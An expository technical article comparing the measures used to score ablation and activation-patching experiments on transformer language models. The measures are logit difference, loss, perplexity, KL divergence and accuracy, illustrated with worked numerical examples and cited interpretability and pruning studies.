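# Perplexity and logit-based measures in ablation studies of language models

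## Ablation and the measures used to score it

An ablation study removes or replaces one part of a neural network and measures how the output changes. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts, use ablation on language models to find which parts a behaviour depends on. Engineers use it to find parts they can delete to make a model smaller or faster. Both must choose a measure of the change, and the same ablation can look serious on one measure and harmless on another. Possible measures include the score the model gives one word, the gap between the scores of two words, the average prediction error over a body of text, and the share of exam questions the model gets right.

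### How a transformer predicts the next token

Almost all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) treat as the standard architecture in *Speech and Language Processing*. A left-to-right transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the older ablation work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

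For each position in the text, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for its position. Each layer then adds to it through two kinds of component.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the current position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every position up to that point. It converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors at those positions, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result at that position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads.

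Because every component adds, the stream at the last position is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m$$

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe GPT-2 small in these terms, with notation close to that of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At the end the model normalises the vector (a step called layer norm) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which has one row $u_v$ for each token $v$. The product is the token's logit $z_v$, an unnormalised score. The softmax turns logits into probabilities:

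$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If we ignore the layer norm, a head's direct effect on the logit of token $v$ is $u_v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the head's output. Its total effect also includes changes in what later components do in response to the changed stream. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect because it removes the head and lets the rest of the model run.

The standard example in this literature is a small grammatical task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The sentences are ordinary English, but a simple rule solves the task (find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the other). Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names from a list of 100 and places and objects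 from a short list of common words. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, however, so about half of the probability went to other tokens. A model can thus rank the two names almost perfectly without giving the correct one a high probability, which suggests that one score is not enough for every purpose.

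### Ways to remove a component

"Removing" a head means replacing its output $h(x)$ on input $x$ with another value $\tilde h(x)$, which the researcher has to choose.

- Zero ablation sets $\tilde h(x) = 0$.
- Mean ablation sets $\tilde h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[h(x')]$, the head's average output over some reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets $\tilde h(x) = h(x')$, the head's output on one other input $x'$.

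Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it is arbitrary. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and zeroing the head removes that constant along with any information the head carried. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results, and they used mean ablation instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also call the mean slightly more principled, reasoning that an activation of zero has no special meaning.

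Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set, so its effect depends on the choice of set. If a head outputs the name it has found, averaging over sentences with different names removes which name it was but keeps the fact that a name belongs there. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as their indirect-object sentences but with three unrelated names. In the indirect-object sentences one name always occurs twice, and averaging over those would have preserved information about that repetition. They also computed a separate mean for each template, since the fifth word may be a verb in one template and a name in another. Two studies that both report "mean ablation" of the same head may therefore have removed different information.

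Activation patching is closely related to ablation. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, and inserts it into a run on a different prompt. Inserting an activation from a corrupted prompt (say, the office sentence with three unrelated names) into the run on the original prompt tests whether the component is necessary for the preference for "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it is the same operation as resample ablation. Inserting an activation from the original prompt into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the preference. They call this denoising, and it has no equivalent in ablation.

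Noising and denoising can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a component C produces the right output only if A and B are both intact. Noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising A has no effect, because B is still intact, and denoising A fully restores the behaviour. Like noising, ablation can make a component look unimportant if it has a working substitute and is removed alone.

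Patching is also more selective than zeroing a component, which destroys everything the component carries. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the activations for the prompt "The Colosseum is in" encode the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that a location should follow. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so any effect must come from components that deal with it. They recommend patching over ablation in most situations for this reason, and because activations from a real prompt tend to leave the model in a more normal state. However, patching requires a suitable second prompt, which is easy to write for the office sentence but hard for a page of Wikipedia.

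### The measures

Below, $y$ is the correct or actual next token, $w$ is a chosen wrong token, $p$ is the intact model's output distribution, and $q$ is the ablated model's.

The target logit is the score of the correct token taken alone, $z_y$. The logit difference sets it against the wrong token:

$$\text{LD} = z_y - z_w$$

In the office sentence that is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The log-probability compares the correct token with the entire vocabulary:

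$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The second term is the log-normaliser. It depends on every logit, including those of words nobody was thinking about.

Loss, or cross-entropy, is the negative log-probability of the actual next token, averaged over the $N$ tokens of a text and measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm):

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t(y_t)$$

Perplexity is its exponential:

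$$\text{PPL} = e^{L}$$

A model that spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens at every step, always including the right one, would have a perplexity of 20. Lower values are better for both measures.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) needs no correct token. It compares the two models' whole distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise, whether the ablation made the predictions better or worse. Swapping $p$ and $q$ can give a different number, so the order has to be reported.

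Accuracy counts the cases in which the correct token or option ranks first:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, y_i = \arg\max_{v \in V} \, p_i(v) \right]$$

The set $V$ can be the whole vocabulary or only the given options. The 99.3% accuracy that Wang and colleagues report is over two options.

The measures can be compared using a hypothetical vocabulary of three words, "Mary", "John" and "the", with logits of 4, 1 and 3. An ablation lowers the logit of "Mary" to 2.5 and leaves the others unchanged.

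| Measure | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Target logit | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.35 | −1.05 |
| Loss on this token | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Perplexity on this token | 1.42 | 2.87 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy against the whole vocabulary | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy against "John" only | 1 | 1 |

A single change to one logit has halved the logit difference, doubled perplexity, and caused one version of accuracy to collapse while leaving the other unchanged. All four results are correct, but they measure different effects of that change.

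### Why studies report different measures

A researcher who studies one behaviour usually has a right token and a wrong one to compare, so the logit difference is the natural choice. In the office sentence, it excludes the effect of any component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, such as one that only registers that a name should come next. Such a component helps the model predict a name but doesn't affect which one it favours. Heimersheim and Nanda also favour the logit difference because components add to the residual stream and the measure is close to a linear function of that stream, so a researcher can divide it among components and see partial effects. They advise computing several measures, since each takes little computation once the model has run, and say they trust the logit difference most where the measures disagree.

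Logit difference is a narrow measure. Researchers have to choose the rival token in advance, and the result holds only for the kind of sentence in the test set. Wang and colleagues learned a good deal about how GPT-2 small picks a name in sentences built from 15 templates, but their logit differences don't measure what the same heads do in a recipe or a news report.

For general damage there is only text. Every position in a document has an actual next token, and no position comes with a designated wrong answer, so researchers fall back on loss or perplexity. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, are a recent case. They asked whether the same attention heads reappear when one trains the same architecture again from a different random starting point. They trained 26 small architectures of 2 to 12 layers, most of them 50 times over, and scored each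 head's stability by how closely its attention weights matched those of its best counterpart in the other runs. To find out whether unstable heads matter, they then zeroed each head in one of the trained models and recorded the change:

$$\Delta\text{PPL} = \text{PPL}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{baseline}}$$

Within each layer, Bali and colleagues correlated the heads' stability with the rise in perplexity. A logit difference would not have worked here, because nobody knew what most of these heads did and the comparison had to treat them all equally. The correlations were small and somewhat noisy, with a negative trend towards the later layers. Bali and colleagues conclude from this trend that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers.

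That conclusion rests on little data. A layer in these models has 8, 12 or 16 heads, so each correlation has at most 16 points. The perplexities come from 100 prompts that ChatGPT wrote for the study, each 15 to 80 tokens long, for a total of at most 8,000 tokens. A large part of perplexity's appeal is that it can in principle be computed over millions of tokens of ordinary text, but a study gets that benefit only if it uses far more text than this.

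Researchers who compress a model by deleting parts of it have to show that what remains is still useful. Users see translations, labels and answers, never logits, so compression studies add benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set an early pattern in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They zeroed heads in a translation transformer with 16 heads per layer and in BERT, a 2018 text encoder that they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They scored the translation model by BLEU, which measures how far the word sequences of a translation overlap with a human reference, and BERT by accuracy.

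Most heads could be removed one at a time with little effect. Of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder self-attention, only 8 changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount when removed, and half of those 8 raised it. Michel and colleagues then removed all but the best head in a layer. This caused no significant loss for any layer in BERT or for most layers in the translation model, but doing it to the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder lowered BLEU by 13.56 points from a baseline of 36.05. When they pruned heads across the entire network, they could remove about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT before any noticeable harm, after which performance fell sharply. Removing half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster on large batches. Speedups like this are the main result of a compression study, but they mean little without the accuracy of the pruned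 model.

Removing heads one at a time reveals little about the effect of removing many together. Eight heads changed the score significantly when removed individually, but the score fell sharply once more than 20% of heads were removed together. Part of this gap may also come from the metric. BLEU depends only on the words the model outputs, and a head can shift many probabilities without changing which word is most likely.

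Researchers now also use benchmarks to study a single ability when that ability takes more than one token to show. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that emerge when developers train a model to reason at length. They zeroed about 5 to 10 such heads in two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and scored the models by pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 30.0 to 26.6 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 26.6 to 16.6 on the 2025 one. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 40.0 to 53.3 on the 2024 AIME but fell from 81.9 to 78.3 on AMC, an easier contest. Park and colleagues suggest that some of the heads may confuse the model. Chance could also explain the results, since the model samples its answers at random and a year's AIME has only 30 problems across its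 two papers. The smaller model's drop in 2024 amounts to one problem. Pass@1 measures what people care about, but it is too coarse to detect small effects.

Retrieval heads, which carry information from a long context into the answer, show a mixture of traditions. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, wanted heads that help when the answer requires interpretation. In their illustration the context links a character called Yuki to the Eiffel Tower, and the head has to attend to "Eiffel Tower" while pushing the output towards "Yuki". Methods that check whether a head attends to the answer word itself would miss it. So Gema and colleagues compute how much a head adds to the logit of the correct answer token $y$ from each position $j$ in the context:

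$$\phi_j = u_y^{\top}\left(\alpha_j W_O v_j\right)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention weight on that position, $v_j$ is the value vector and $W_O$ is the output matrix. They sum this over the relevant passage, subtract the contribution of the rest of the context (adjusted for length), and rank heads by the result. The score measures a head's direct effect on the target token's logit, without comparing that logit to a rival token's.

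For the test, they disabled the top-ranked heads and switched to scoring the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, in order but not necessarily adjacent, that an answer shares with the reference. They disabled each head by replacing its query vector with its average, which disrupts where the head attends but leaves the rest of its computation in place. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, disabling 50 heads lowered ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 heads from the best earlier method lowered it to 0.292, and disabling random heads barely changed it.

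If Gema and colleagues had scored the ablation by the answer's logit, the result would have been close to circular, since removing heads that raise a logit should lower it. Answer overlap, measured by ROUGE-L, helps because it falls only if the generated text gets worse. As a further check, they disabled heads that contribute strongly to the right answer's logit from elsewhere in the context, and ROUGE-L stayed near its baseline. They also confirmed that the model could still do sums and recall facts from training, which matters because a model that had stopped producing sensible text would also have a ROUGE-L of zero. Their ranking was not always better. On Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, a simpler score that used only attention weights found heads whose removal did more damage at depths of 20 and 50.

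| What the study asks | Example | What it removes | How it scores the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model do one task? | Wang and colleagues | Heads in GPT-2 small, by mean ablation | Logit difference |
| Which heads retrieve an answer from context? | Gema and colleagues | Heads ranked by logit contribution, by averaging their queries | ROUGE-L |
| How much does each head matter in general? | Bali and colleagues | Single heads, by zero ablation | Change in perplexity |
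| How much can one delete? | Michel and colleagues | One head up to most of the network's heads, by zero ablation | BLEU and accuracy |

Studies often rank components by one measure and test the ranking by another, and the two measures can disagree. Michel and colleagues ordered heads for pruning by how sensitive the loss was to each, then judged the outcome by BLEU and accuracy. Somewhat surprisingly, this worked better than ordering heads by how much BLEU and accuracy changed when each was removed alone. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) compared two rankings in a classifier that flags prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions). One ranking used each head's contribution to the logit difference between "injection" and "benign", and the other multiplied that contribution by the head's share of the residual stream. They removed the top six heads under each ranking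 and measured F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. For heads that dominate when the classifier correctly catches an attack, the combined ranking lowered F1 more (0.014 against 0.009). For heads that dominate when it correctly passes a harmless prompt, the plain logit ranking lowered F1 more (0.015 against 0.009). These differences are too small to strongly favor either ranking as a guide to accuracy.

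## What each measure registers when the output changes

Every measure of an ablation depends on the model's output logits, so algebra can settle much of what each one responds to before anyone runs a model. The most useful fact is that loss is the log-normaliser minus the target logit. At a position whose actual next token is $y$,

$$L = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

A study that scores an ablation by the target logit leaves out the log-normaliser, which can change by just as much.

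### How a logit change reaches the loss

Suppose an ablation changes each logit $z_v$ by an amount $a_v$. The target logit changes by $a_y$. The log-normaliser changes by the logarithm of an average of $e^{a_v}$, in which each token counts in proportion to its intact probability $p_v$:

$$\Delta L = \log\sum_v p_v e^{a_v} - a_y$$

If the ablation raises the logit of one wrong token $v$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the loss rises by about $p_v\,\varepsilon$, while raising the target logit by $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss by about $(1-p_y)\,\varepsilon$. If a wrong token has a probability of one in a million, even raising its logit by 10 adds only about 0.02 nats to the loss.

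In a trained model, a large change to a logit can have little effect on the output probabilities. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and wrote out the direct effect of each input token on each logit. For the input token "IN", the largest of these effects raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model lower that logit so much that the effect barely changes the output probabilities. Its influence on the output distribution is about a thousand times smaller than that of the strongest direct connections.

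If every $a_v$ equals the same constant, the log-normaliser and the target logit both change by that constant, so the loss and every probability stay the same. This is the shift invariance of the softmax, and it means that a target logit has no natural zero point.

A real component can easily shift all the logits together. A head with output $h$ directly changes the logit of token $v$ by $u_v \cdot h$ (again ignoring the layer norm). Write $\bar u$ for the average of the unembedding rows over the vocabulary. Then

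$$u_v \cdot h = \bar u \cdot h + (u_v - \bar u)\cdot h$$

The target logit includes a component that is the same for every token and so has no effect on the prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda call the raw answer logit "somewhat unprincipled" for this reason, though they find it tends to work in practice. One remedy is to keep the average logit at zero, which the interpretability library TransformerLens does by default. Similarly, for questions with four options, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four.

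Centring removes only a uniform shift in the logits. If a component raises the logits of a few hundred names, the average over 50,000 tokens hardly changes, so the centred logit of "Mary" still rises by nearly the full amount.

Large logit changes can leave the loss almost unchanged, but a large change in loss requires a large change in at least one logit. In *DV-Lens*, a study of how individual weights affect the output, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss on any token changes by at most twice the largest absolute logit change. Shifting every logit equally doesn't affect the loss, so the changes can be centred first, which makes the limit the gap between the largest and smallest $a_v$.

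### Three changes to one prediction

In a hypothetical vocabulary of four tokens, the intact model assigns logits of 5 to "Mary", 2 to "John", 1 to "the" and 0 to a fourth word. The corresponding probabilities are 93.0%, 4.6%, 1.7% and 0.6%. The actual next token is "Mary". Three separate ablations change the intact model's logits. The first lowers all four by 3, the second lowers the logits of both names by 2, and the third raises the logit of "John" by 2.

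| Measure | Intact | All logits fall by 3 | Both names fall by 2 | "John" rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Target logit minus mean logit | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Log-normaliser | 5.072 | 2.072 | 3.211 | 5.331 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.810 | 0.718 |
| Probability of "Mary" minus that of "John" | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.769 | 0.454 |
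| Loss | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.211 | 0.331 |
| Perplexity | 1.075 | 1.075 | 1.235 | 1.393 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Accuracy against the whole vocabulary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The target logit and the loss rank the three ablations in opposite orders. The uniform shift lowers the target logit the most but doesn't change the loss. Raising "John" increases the loss the most without changing the target logit.

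When the logits of both names fall by 2, the logit difference stays at 3. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the log-normaliser, so the difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and "Mary" remains about 20 times as likely as "John". But the names' combined probability falls from 97.7% to 85.0%, and the probability they lose goes to "the" and the fourth word.

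*Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding circuits, also reports the difference between the two probabilities, partly because other tokens can absorb a disproportionate share of the probability. In the example, this difference drops from 0.884 to 0.769 when both names fall. The measure also works for tasks with many right answers. If the model has to complete a range with a later year, the measure is the total probability of all the later years minus that of the rest.

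When the logit for "John" rises by 2, the target logit doesn't change. Removing a head that suppresses a wrong answer can have this effect, so a study that tracks only the target logit would give such a head a score of zero. The logit difference falls by 2, but it would also fall by 2 if the ablation lowered "Mary" instead. The loss differs between the two cases here, rising to 0.331 when "John" goes up by 2 and to 0.440 when "Mary" goes down by 2, because lowering "Mary" weakens it relative to every other token, not only "John". But a rise in loss alone doesn't show which change caused it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also checking the individual logits or log-probabilities, because boosting the right answer and inhibiting wrong ones probably involve different mechanisms.

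KL divergence responds to the last two ablations. It doesn't depend on which token actually comes next, so its values would be the same if that token were "the". Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence from 0.092 to 0.161 when the probabilities of both names fall, and from 0.167 to 0.269 when the probability of "John" rises.

### Saturation and thresholds

Loss can't go below zero, so it falls only slightly when an already confident prediction improves. Raising the logit of "Mary" from 5 to 7 lowers the loss by 0.062, while lowering it from 5 to 3 raises the loss by 0.368, about six times as much. The logit difference changes by 2 in both cases.

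This curvature makes a component's score depend on what else the researcher has removed. Suppose two heads each contribute 2 to the logit of "Mary" and do nothing else. Removing either one raises the loss by 0.368 nats. Removing the other as well brings the logit down to 1 and raises the loss by a further 1.186 nats, so the head removed second looks about three times as important despite their identical contributions. Each removal lowers the logit difference by 2, regardless of order. This may partly explain why Michel and colleagues could remove most heads individually with little effect but not together, although heads in a real network also interact.

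Probability responds even more unevenly. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In their example, GPT-2 medium is given a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Around layer 17, a modest increase in the logit difference appears as a jump in probability, and after that layer the log-probability levels off.

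Accuracy changes only when the ranking changes. "Mary" leads by 3 in the example, so "John" has to gain more than 3 before accuracy changes. An ablation could halve the logit difference in every sentence that Wang and colleagues tested without changing the accuracy. If "Mary" led by only 0.1, a small change could take accuracy on that sentence from 1 to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that whichever component pushes the model over the threshold can then appear solely responsible, when many components contributed.

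Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks with longer answers can also stay the same while perplexity rises. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) describes the usual scoring rule, which adds up the loss over the tokens of each option and chooses the option with the smallest total. Suppose the right answer has a total loss of 4 nats, the wrong one has 6, and each is four tokens long. If compression adds 3 nats to both, the totals become 7 and 9, so the model still chooses the right answer, but perplexity on that answer rises from 2.7 to 5.8.

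Logit difference has no floor or ceiling, but it can improve when a model breaks. Suppose the correct answer had been "John", which starts 3 logits behind "Mary". An ablation that makes all logits equal raises the logit difference from −3 to 0, even though the loss on "John" gets worse. That loss rises from 3.1 nats to about 10.8, which is the loss for every token when the distribution over a 50,000-token vocabulary is flat. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular risk when patching into a corrupted run, because the model then usually starts out favouring the wrong answer.

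### Why an ablation can lower the loss

Removing a component sometimes improves a score, as it did for four of the translation heads that Michel and colleagues tested. Loss can fall on a single token simply because the ablation happened to favour that token. To see when it falls on average, let $r_v$ be the true frequency with which token $v$ follows a given context, and let $q_v$ be the ablated model's probability for it. The expected change in loss is the average of $\log(p_v/q_v)$ under the true frequencies. Adding and subtracting the same average under $p$ gives

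$$\mathbb{E}_r[\Delta L] = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + \sum_v (r_v - p_v)\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

Cui and colleagues prove the version for a single observed token, where $r$ is 1 for that token and 0 for the others. The KL term is never negative and equals the average increase in loss that the ablation would cause if the intact model's probabilities were exactly right. In that case the other term is zero. Otherwise, the other term depends on whether the ablation moves the probabilities towards the true frequencies or away from them.

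The ablation that lowers both names by 2 shows how this works. If the text continues with "Mary", the loss rises by 0.139. If it continues with "the", the loss falls by 1.861, from 4.072 to 2.211. Now suppose that "Mary" follows this context 90% of the time and "the" follows 10% of the time. The average change is

$$0.9 \times 0.139 - 0.1 \times 1.861 \approx -0.061$$

The KL term is the same 0.092 as before, and the calibration term is −0.153. The intact model gave "the" a probability of 1.7%, although the word makes up 10% of continuations, and the ablation raised that probability to 11.0%. In this example, the ablation lowers average loss whenever words other than the two names make up more than about 7% of continuations.

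There is another way to write the same result. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, notes that cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the reference distribution. Entropy of the true frequencies doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_r[\Delta L] = D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,q) - D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)$$

An ablation therefore lowers the expected loss exactly when it reduces this divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. In the example, the divergence falls from 0.147 to 0.086. KL divergence from the intact model registers this improvement as a deviation of 0.092. That can be useful because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an incomplete circuit can look complete under a signed score when it leaves out components that hurt the answer. KL divergence prevents this, although it also picks up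 changes that the researcher may not care about.

If the intact model is close to the true distribution, KL divergence and the increase in loss should be similar. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) compares KL divergence and perplexity as guides for choosing which layers to patch when building models sized between a small student and a larger teacher. Perplexity did about as well as KL divergence from the teacher, especially on classification tasks. According to the paper, this is expected when the teacher is strong. KL divergence gave the most consistent results across models, particularly in text generation.

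How accurate a model's probabilities are is partly an empirical question. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the predictions it gives a 70% probability turn out to be right. We can generally expect calibration on text like the training data because, if the probabilities were wrong in a simple, systematic way, a simple correction would lower the loss, and training would probably have found it. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves that, for predictors of a single yes-or-no outcome, poor calibration implies that simple post-processing can noticeably reduce the loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models, using a correction that multiplies all the probabilities above a threshold by the same factor.

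Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, report strong evidence from earlier work that base models, trained only to predict text, usually have calibrated next-token probabilities. In their own experiments on question answering, instruction tuning by reinforcement learning systematically broke calibration. They measured confidence in the meaning of whole answers, so their result is only indirect evidence about next-token probabilities in tuned models. Still, an ablation seems to have more room to lower the loss in a chat model than in a base model, and on unusual text than on text like the training data.

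Calibration in this sense doesn't guarantee that an ablation will raise the loss. A model can be overconfident about names in one kind of sentence and underconfident in another, with the errors cancelling among predictions of equal confidence. An ablation that lowers the probability of names only in the first kind of sentence would reduce the average loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for each version of calibration, a model is calibrated exactly when no perturbation in a corresponding family can reduce its loss. One such perturbation shifts probability away from the favoured answer whenever confidence is 70%. The logit changes from removing a head need not belong to any such family.

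Training gives a more direct argument. Suppose a model has reached a point where no small change to its weights would lower its training objective, which consists of the loss plus a weight-decay penalty of $\tfrac{\omega}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weights. Cui and colleagues derive the exact cost of replacing weights with the average of their group. Applied to deleting a whole weight matrix $W$, the same algebra gives

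$$\Delta L = \omega\,\lVert W\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right] + R$$

where $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. The first two terms can't be negative. The remainder $R$ arises because the logits don't respond to the deletion in a straight line, and it can have either sign. On the training distribution, then, deletion can lower the loss only through $R$. The conditions are quite idealised, however. The loss of the tiny model that Turner and colleagues studied was still falling when they stopped training, and a model that is at an optimum for its training data need not be at one for whatever text a researcher uses to evaluate an ablation.

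### What happens when the change is small

Most single components change the output only slightly, and for small changes KL divergence has a simple form. Writing it in terms of the logit changes gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \log\sum_v p_v e^{a_v} - \sum_v p_v a_v$$

Expanding the first term for small $a$ gives the mean of $a$ under $p$, plus half its variance, plus smaller terms. The means cancel, leaving

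$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_p(a), \qquad \text{Var}_p(a) = \sum_v p_v a_v^2 - \Big(\sum_v p_v a_v\Big)^2$$

A uniform shift in the logits has zero variance, which is correct because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The variance is large when an ablation moves the logits of plausible tokens by different amounts. If only one logit changes, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}p_j(1-p_j)a_j^2$, so a change of 0.2 gives a KL divergence of about 0.005 for a token at 50% but only 0.00002 for a token at 0.1%.

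This approximation is inaccurate for logit changes as large as 2. It gives 0.046 instead of the true 0.092 when both names' logits fall by 2, and 0.088 instead of 0.167 when the logit for "John" rises by 2. For changes of 0.2, it is about 6% too low in both cases.

Turner and colleagues score each weight's "effectiveness" as half this variance, averaged over text. They also score its "helpfulness", the average rise in loss when they remove the weight. Effectiveness has no sign, so a useful weight and a harmful one of equal influence get the same score. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, but those of moderate effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. Half the variance, and the KL divergence it approximates, may therefore be a reasonable guide to usefulness at the top of a ranking but a poor one in the middle.

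Estimating the sign takes a lot of text. To first order, the change in loss on a token is

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_v p_v a_v - a_y$$

This is proportional to the size of the logit changes, while KL divergence is proportional to their square. If the model's probabilities match the text, the first-order parts cancel on average and only the KL term remains. So if the logit changes have standard deviation $\sigma$ under $p$, the loss changes on individual tokens scatter by about $\sigma$ around a mean of only $\sigma^2/2$. For the mean to be twice its standard error, a study needs roughly

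$$N \approx \frac{16}{\sigma^2}$$

independent tokens. With $\sigma = 0.1$ that is 1,600 tokens. With $\sigma = 0.01$ it is 160,000, for a mean change of 0.00005 nats. By this reckoning, the 8,000 tokens that Bali and colleagues used could at best resolve a loss change of about 0.001 nats. Turner and colleagues averaged helpfulness over a billion tokens for each weight they sampled, and found that even clearly helpful weights typically lowered the loss on some batches of 16,384 tokens and raised it on others. KL divergence avoids the part of this noise that comes from which token happens to follow, because it averages over the whole vocabulary at each position.

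Very small KL values have a numerical problem instead. In the usual sum, the terms $p_v\log(p_v/q_v)$ have mixed signs and nearly cancel when the distributions are almost equal. Amos shows that rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can then exceed the true divergence. He rewrites the sum so that no term is negative:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v\left(e^{s_v} - 1 - s_v\right), \qquad s_v = \log\frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

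This helps only if the program also computes $s_v$ from differences between the logits rather than from two separately rounded log-probabilities. Amos tests the arithmetic on small examples but doesn't measure how often the errors matter in practice. They should matter most when a study ranks many weak components in low precision.

### From single tokens to a whole text

Loss on a text is an average over tokens, so an effect confined to a few of them shrinks in proportion. If an ablation adds 2 nats at 1% of positions and changes nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by 0.02 nats. A model with a perplexity of 10 goes to

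$$10 \times e^{0.02} \approx 10.2$$

At the affected positions, the ablation cuts the probability of the right token to less than a seventh of its original value, which could mean that the model has lost an ability entirely. An ablation that adds 0.02 nats at every position gives the same perplexity, and so does one that adds 2.5 nats at 2% of positions and removes 0.5 nats at 6%. Average KL divergence also shrinks when the effect is rare, but changes at different positions can't cancel out because KL divergence is never negative at any position.

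A logit difference over a set of test sentences doesn't have this problem if every sentence involves the behaviour in question. A head that matters only for repeated names can have its full effect in all the sentences that Wang and colleagues generated, but in a book it would affect only the few places where a choice between names arises. Conversely, a head that contributes slightly to every word of the book will hardly change the choice between two names, but it can measurably affect the loss.

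Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a rise of $\Delta L$ in the loss multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta L}$. One extra nat multiplies any perplexity by 2.72, but the absolute rise depends on the starting value. A perplexity of 5 rises by 8.6 to 13.6, while a perplexity of 20 rises by 34.4 to 54.4. Conversely, a one-point rise in perplexity corresponds to 0.18 nats for a model that starts at 5 and 0.05 nats for a model that starts at 20.

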